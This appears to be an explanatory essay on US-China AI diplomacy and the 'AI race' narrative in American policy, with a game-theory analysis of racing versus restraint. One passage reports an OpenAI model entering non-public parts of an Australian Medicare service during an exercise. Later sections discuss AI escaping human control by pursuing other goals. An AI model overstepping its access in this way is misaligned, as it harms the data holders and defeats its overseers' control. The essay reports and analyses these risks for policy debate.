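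Regular tests of a US-China hotline would show whether anyone answers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported comparisons with the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link that operators tested every hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Joint exercises could build that habit, and would reveal disagreements about thresholds before an emergency.

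The hardest part may be getting information from companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A warning that took three months to reach Beijing would be useless in a crisis, even if the two governments could communicate easily.

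Even well-informed officials might hesitate to send a warning. The Americans would reveal what an unreleased model could do, and the Chinese reply might show which of the port's defences had failed. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could slow even that.

The channel has almost no record to judge so far. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying in his November speech that the two governments "are establishing" it. According to EconoTimes, public documents do not name its staff, set a threshold or explain what should follow a warning. Neither government has announced a test of the channel or a real message sent through it.

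### Which government needed the talks

Each side has told its public that the other came to the talks because it was behind in AI. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails.

Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at an AI conference in Shanghai. A commentary in the state-run Global Times said American "panic makes sense" now that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The commentary argued that Washington had given up on forcing China out of the race and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

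This explanation doesn't fit the dates. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the dialogue, two months before the Shanghai conference and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Those events may have made Washington more eager to talk by September, but they can't explain the original decision. Lee's account of Chinese worries about Mythos fits the timing better and partly supports Bessent. But the Americans were nervous about Mythos too, so a shared fear of what such models could do explains the talks at least as well as weakness on either side.

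Other Chinese criticism has been more accurate. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on chips. He expected American efforts to contain China to become more obvious after the midterms. The September agreement had no thresholds or penalties, and the new chip rule came soon after the midterms, though it was already in preparation before them.

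Chen also accused Washington of using the talks to write global rules in its own favour. Bessent had given some grounds for this accusation in May, when he said the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". China has similar ambitions, since the Global Times commentary predicted that it would help shape the world's AI rules.

The Fudan paper is more hopeful than Chen and sees practical value in talks even without a large agreement. It calls chips the easiest test of whether both governments are sincere. From Beijing's point of view, Washington did badly on that test in 2026, because it kept chip controls out of the September talks and then tightened them. Beijing also contributed to the chip dispute by holding up purchases of Nvidia's H200.

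### Rapprochement, narrow deals or a lead

People who want the two countries to cooperate on AI risk disagree about what has to come first. Robert Wright, whose book on AI, *The God Test*, came out in 2026, thinks they need to repair their whole relationship first. He argues in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* that threats from uncontrolled AI cross borders too easily for any country to protect itself alone, so staying safe will take increasingly detailed coordination between Washington and Beijing.

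Wright doubts that formal agreements can supply enough information for this. He also wants deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, because people who work together learn what the other country is doing. He calls this "organic transparency". An American researcher who collaborates with a Chinese laboratory might notice a dangerous project that an inspector would miss.

Some hawkish analysts who worry about AI safety think this asks for too much. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements while remaining enemies, and think Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI.

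Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, has a more specific reason to want a deal. Nobody knows how to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, so he expects China to find ways to misuse any powerful American model after its release. He therefore thinks the US government should hold such models back for longer testing, but China could use each delay to catch up. Harris concludes that Washington will eventually need either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to disrupt Chinese AI development by means short of war. He admits that verifying a treaty would be very hard.

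Noah Smith would put the American lead first. In the 2026 Noahpinion essay, he calls the Chinese Communist Party power-seeking and thinks it would be more likely to accept strict safeguards, or perhaps even rules on the pace of development, if the US had a comfortable lead. Bessent made a similar argument in May.

The events of 2026 give Smith some support, because China agreed to talks soon after an American company showed it a capability that China lacked. But China has so far agreed only to talk and to exchange warnings. The country that is behind would find a limit on the models themselves harder to accept, as the Soviet Union once did with limits on missiles. Smith's approach also depends on the US keeping its lead, partly through chip controls, the policy Beijing most wants to change.

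Wright's strongest evidence is that the dispute over arms for Taiwan ended the US-China nuclear talks, which shows that disputes over other issues can end a narrow negotiation. An AI channel could end the same way, probably during a crisis, when both countries would need it most. But the leaders still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after Washington filed its chip rule, so the talks continued despite at least one serious dispute.

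A full rapprochement would also take years, while AI models change within months. It might not provide the transparency Wright hopes for, either. China and the United States have traded heavily for decades, yet their leading AI laboratories still keep much of their work secret from rival companies and foreign governments.

The case for a narrow deal is the most convincing of these arguments when applied to an incident channel. Each government gains if the other explains an accident quickly, and neither has to give up a model or a chip. Sharing methods for testing models is a little harder, because a developer can also use a test for dangerous hacking skills to learn which skills to improve. Limits on the most capable models would be much harder, because each government would have to check what the other's companies were building in private. Wright may be correct that this degree of openness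 requires a better relationship, but the two countries don't need one to agree on a telephone number and a list of emergencies.

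## The AI race narrative in American policy

The Trump administration agreed in 2026 to talk to Beijing about AI risks, but continued to describe AI as a race that the United States had to win. The strongest version of this AI race narrative is that whichever country first gains a decisive lead will dominate the other permanently. Whether or not Niall Ferguson is right about a second Cold War, officials who apply the idea to AI start to judge a safety test or an environmental review by how much it might help China, as well as by the burden it imposes and the harm it prevents at home.

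### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official version of the narrative. It opens by claiming that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win "just like we won the space race".

The space race is an odd model because it had a clear end, when Americans walked on the Moon and everyone knew who had won. The plan has several measures of victory, including the most powerful models, the largest AI "ecosystem" and allies who build on American technology. None of them has an end date, so a government can keep invoking the race for as long as it likes.

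The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, not a law. China is a direct reason for some of the recommendations, an indirect reason for others, and not obviously a reason for a few.

| Recommendation | Connection with China |
| --- | --- |
| Enforce chip export controls more strictly and close gaps in them | Direct |
| Counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules | Direct |
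| Compare the American military's use of AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and speed it up | Direct |
| Exempt data centres from some environmental reviews and offer them federal land | Indirect: China has expanded its electricity grid much faster |
| Take a state's AI rules into account when giving it federal AI money | Indirect: fewer rules should mean faster American companies |
| Review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for burdens on AI | Indirect, for the same reason |
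| Remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk | None |
| Help courts to detect faked evidence | None |

The race narrative matters most where a policy's connection to China is indirect. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, protects consumers, and an order against a company that misused their data has no obvious bearing on China. The order becomes a national security matter only if one assumes that any burden on an American AI company slows the whole country down.

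The plan is milder on state laws than its language about "onerous regulation" suggests. The White House accepted that states may pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, but people could easily disagree about which laws qualify.

The White House also called for safety measures, including research on how models reach their answers and how to control them, government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, and stronger biosecurity. A race can justify these measures too, since a military can't rely on a model it doesn't understand. But they mainly involve the government learning more about AI, whereas the deregulatory measures remove obligations from companies.

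### How companies promoted the race

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news site Transformer in spring 2026, traces the companies' part in spreading the narrative. It draws on research its writer did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and two others.

In 2017, the year China published its national AI plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook was in trouble over the misuse of personal data, warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas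 such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Military suppliers that promoted the AI race narrative had contracts to win. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after he attended Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

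Other companies used the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the administration asked for ideas for its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and used the rivalry to argue for data centres, government contracts and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that, in the same consultation, Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models and Anthropic wanted the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment.

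President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the industry much of what it had asked for. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) compiled praise for it, including from an association of smaller technology companies that commended the plan for countering "China's growing influence".

This is good evidence of the companies' motives but weaker evidence of their influence, because lobbyists choose arguments that their audience already likes. In the Transformer article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says that people in Washington can get almost anything approved by linking it to China. If she is right, the companies were exploiting an existing fear, though they may also have added to it.

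The companies also disagreed about chip exports. Anthropic argued that beating China meant denying it chips, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Joe Biden's administration mostly agreed with Anthropic, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks with Nvidia. Both sides described their policy as winning the race, so the race narrative doesn't explain why a government chose one policy over the other.

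Transformer discloses its own connection to this dispute. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and under that name it funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

### What officials feared for themselves

Transformer cites *Wired* reporting that traced the chip controls of October 2022 to a few officials with backgrounds in research and policy, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Lobbying by AI companies is a poor explanation for the controls, because they cost Nvidia and other American designers sales in one of their largest markets, and Biden's officials introduced them a month before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. After ChatGPT, some of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever had it first a lasting advantage.

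These officials formed their views in contact with the industry. Matheny had served on a national commission on AI that was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and included many industry insiders. In 2021 the commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI.

But officials also had evidence independent of Silicon Valley. China had published its ambitions, and its military was asking suppliers for software to find American ships. The Pentagon named China as a strategic competitor in early 2018, before most of this lobbying.

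Politicians also had voters to consider. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 72% rated their worry about China taking the lead at six or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND inferred that this worry comes from general attitudes to China rather than from anything specific to AI.

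When the Action Plan came out, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't exaggerating the race. One observer, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it "an AI arms race", a description that investors in technology companies have reason to like.

The lobbying account therefore explains deregulation best and chip controls and military AI least well. Companies stood to gain from deregulation, and its link with China is indirect. Officials had their own reasons for chip controls and military AI, and some of the biggest companies stood to lose.

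### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether a country that wants to be secure should weaken its AI rules to move faster, leaving aside whether "race" is the right word. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it should, which he sums up as "win first, tidy up later". In his view, this belief makes sense only if three assumptions are all true, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it.

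The first claim is that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for that. On a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He argues that AI spreads quickly because the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, developers released about two-thirds of 2023's major new models openly, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next.

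Percentages like these can make models look closer than they are, and the American lead grew again in the autumn of 2026. But the better estimates still put the lead at months rather than years, which supports Abiri. Hawks can also argue from a short lead. If the United States is six months ahead, a rule that delays every new model by six months would erase that lead.

A lot therefore depends on the second assumption, that regulation slows companies enough to matter. Abiri thinks good rules can speed them up, because a company that knows what the law requires can invest with confidence. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. This gives his argument some support, but a carmaker has years to redesign an engine, while an AI company may release several models in one year. Some rules also slow companies much more than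 others. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees some weeks, while waiting for a government licence could take months.

The third assumption is that getting there first makes a country safer on balance. Abiri looks at three periods:

- In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which become easier if nobody has to label AI content or answer for the damage.
- In the medium term, advanced models could help small groups to make biological weapons, unless someone tests the models and screens orders for DNA.
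- In the long term, companies in a hurry could release an AGI that nobody can control.

In each case, the country that rushes endangers itself as well as its rival. This is the best part of Abiri's argument, though American rules can't do much about a Chinese model that anyone can download. He would answer that each government's deregulation encourages the other's, which explains his title.

China only partly fits that title. When it issued its generative AI rules in 2023, it dropped the draft's requirement for a licence before release, apparently to help its companies. But it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict political censorship. Chinese companies face more government control than American ones in these respects, yet their models have stayed within months of the frontier.

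The race argument does not always succeed in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that China would otherwise win the AI arms race, but the measure never became law.

### Is China in the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that China competes in AI, so his claim is narrower than critics sometimes suppose.

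China's published plans support him. According to Transformer, the AI Plus policy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Its economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry without letting one country dominate the others. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's scarce computing power into one project, as a government in a hurry to build AGI presumably would.

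Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, think that true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

Chinese companies are less cautious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. The description "almost entirely" American is therefore too strong if it covers companies' aims, though none of the three has promised that AGI would give Beijing global dominance.

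Xi Jinping's language is competitive. In 2018 he told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Abiri also quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who described AI in the *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". These statements are about leadership in an important technology, and an American official could reasonably find them alarming without concluding that China expects a single winner.

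Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese superintelligence programme, since the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years. But a serious attempt would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than laboratories, and China is short of chips.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's deeper worry is that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling if Chinese leaders come to believe that Washington is racing for dominance and decide that they must race too. There is a little evidence of this. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it comes from the group whose position American policy might weaken.

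### The case for staying ahead

People can want the United States to race even if China has no plan for superintelligence, as long as they believe that China might adopt one later and that being second would then be disastrous.

Amadori and colleagues call the belief behind this the "dominance doctrine". It assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could use its models to design new weapons, disable the other side's computers and perhaps stop its nuclear missiles. After that, it could prevent anyone else from catching up.

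Each step is uncertain, and the doctrine also assumes that people can control a superintelligent system. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day make a lead permanent. Even if he is right about China's present aims, that possibility still gives American planners reason to worry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead is also good for safety. A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make its systems safe, while one that is level with its rival can't stop without falling behind. The leading country could also negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. After making this argument, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bets on chips, energy and data centres, so he now profits if his advice is followed.

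The Cold War shows the risk of one-sided restraint. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. In AI, the leading country would risk more by stopping because it could lose its lead.

The trailing country has a different reason for suspicion, since limits could keep it behind. Hatz cites a RAND study of the Baruch Plan, which concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to attack. If AI follows the same pattern, Beijing won't accept strict limits while it is behind, nor will Washington want them once China has overtaken it.

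These are strong arguments against the United States stopping AI development alone, but they do much less to justify the indirect measures in the Action Plan. A lead of several months doesn't depend on whether the Federal Trade Commission enforces an old order, and Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the government uses some of its lead to improve safety.

### Three ways to lose

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers for the United States, two of them familiar from older arms races.

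The first danger of an AI race is that America could lose it. The second is war. A rival's AI capabilities are harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so both governments might enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave them less time to think. A government that saw its rival's AI suddenly improving itself might also attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues admit that such an attack is hard to imagine at present, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think it would become more likely if the improvement were obvious, and that a race would make the dispute over Taiwan, the source of so many chips, more dangerous.

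The third danger is that people lose control of the technology. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they can't be sure why it behaves that way, and it may pursue other goals once it is more powerful. Racing increases this danger because it leaves less time for safety research and makes the two countries less willing to share their findings. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

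The first two dangers would usually leave somebody better off, or at least less badly off, but if humans lose control of AI, both countries lose, whichever was ahead. The United States therefore has a reason to help China make its AI safe, which competitors in an ordinary race don't have. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since neither country wants the other to have an accident.

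They also respond to Aschenbrenner, whose plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States extended its lead, that Washington could then impose its terms at an acceptable cost, and that it would use that lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little interest in whether a superintelligent system would do what people intend. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

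Their case depends heavily on superintelligence being both possible and hard to control. A reader who expects AI to develop like electricity will worry less about the third danger, but will also have less reason to race.

### Racing as a two-player game

A simple game shows why beliefs about the prize matter so much. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race or to restrain AI development, for example by waiting for safety tests. In each cell, the first number is the value of the result to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, so only their order and rough size matter.

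| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, but a country that restrains alone gets nothing, so each has to guess what the other will do. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it yields 4 if the other side restrains and 0 if it doesn't. Racing yields 3 and 2 in the same two cases, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3.

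In this version, neither country wants to exploit the other. They race only if they don't trust each other enough, so anything that raises trust above two-thirds, such as inspections or a record of kept promises, can get them to the better result.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything, which can happen without any change in the technology. The value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every value of *p*. Even a government certain that the other would hold back would race, and both would end up with 2 instead of 4.

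The narrative does damage even before that point. If racing alone is worth 3.5, each side needs to be 80% sure that the other won't race, and if it is worth 4, each side needs to be completely sure.

One country's belief in the bigger prize is also enough to cause a race. Suppose the United States values racing alone at 5 and China still values it at 3. The United States will race whatever China does. China knows this and would get 0 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's self-fulfilling prophecy works this way.

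The third danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, losing control of AI, favors restraint instead. Suppose that racing carries a 40% chance of losing control, and that losing control is worth 0, the same as restraining alone. The value of racing alone then falls from 5 to 3, and that of mutual racing from 2 to 1.2. Restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least about 55% likely to restrain. With these numbers, restraint becomes possible again once both governments put the chance of losing control above 20%. A government can therefore believe in a winner-takes-all prize and still have reason to hold back if it takes the danger seriously. The argument fails if the government thinks that defeat by China would be much worse than losing control of AI.

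The game leaves out a good deal:

- It has two players, but real decisions also involve companies that may profit from racing even when their country doesn't.
- The countries choose once. In reality they can watch each other, retaliate and change their minds, which makes cooperation easier if they can see what the other is doing.
- It treats the two countries as equals, although the United States is ahead and would give up more by stopping.
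- It offers only two choices. A country can require safety tests that cost little time and still compete, which is Abiri's point about regulation.

Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending more on safety sometimes increases the overall risk, because it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. That result gives Aschenbrenner some support, since a country with a comfortable lead is under less pressure.

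### Does race language change opinions?

There seems to be no published experiment that compares support for AI regulation among people who have and haven't heard that the United States is racing China. The closest, from 2018, concerned military spending and cooperation.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (GovAI 2019) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. Researchers first told all respondents that leading analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning, then randomly assigned them to read one of three short articles or none. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

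Most of the messages had very little effect, but GovAI reported that Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The warning did not significantly raise support for cooperation, and the patriotic article had no clear effect on support for either.

The experiment does not show that race language is harmless. Everyone in it, including those who read no article, had already heard about the arms race, so the researchers could measure the effect of a further message but not of the race framing itself. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and Americans now know far more about AI.

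The same survey found that many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

More recent polls suggest that the race argument has not persuaded most voters to give up regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. This is consistent with RAND's finding that most Americans want their country to lead, because people can care about a lead and still accept some risk to it. But the poll forced people to choose between two options, and answers to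 such questions depend a lot on the wording.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international over national regulation. China and the United States are the two countries whose agreement on international rules matters most, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The experiment did not test whether talk of an AI race explains the Chinese and American responses.

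### The narrative since relations eased

The race narrative persisted after the Busan truce of October 2025, at least in Washington's public language, which suggests that it doesn't simply follow the state of US-China relations. In June 2026, a month after Trump's visit to Beijing, the White House's *AI Action Plan* website still carried the line about a race for global dominance. So did the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page in July. Old web pages are weak evidence, though, because officials may not have updated them.

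Newer statements are more convincing evidence of the race narrative. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, the month of Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Rendall and colleagues. He was resisting calls to slow AI down at the time.

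The government's actions were less consistent. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and they take the H200 sales as a sign that the US hasn't always behaved like a country in a race. The government then tightened the controls again in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in the spring that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, but he was soon leading the talks with China.

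The narrative survived partly because competition in AI continued, with companies in both countries releasing better models, and partly because much of its use is in domestic politics. A company that opposes a state safety law can point to China's latest model however well the two presidents are getting on, so the tariff truce gave such companies no reason to drop the argument.
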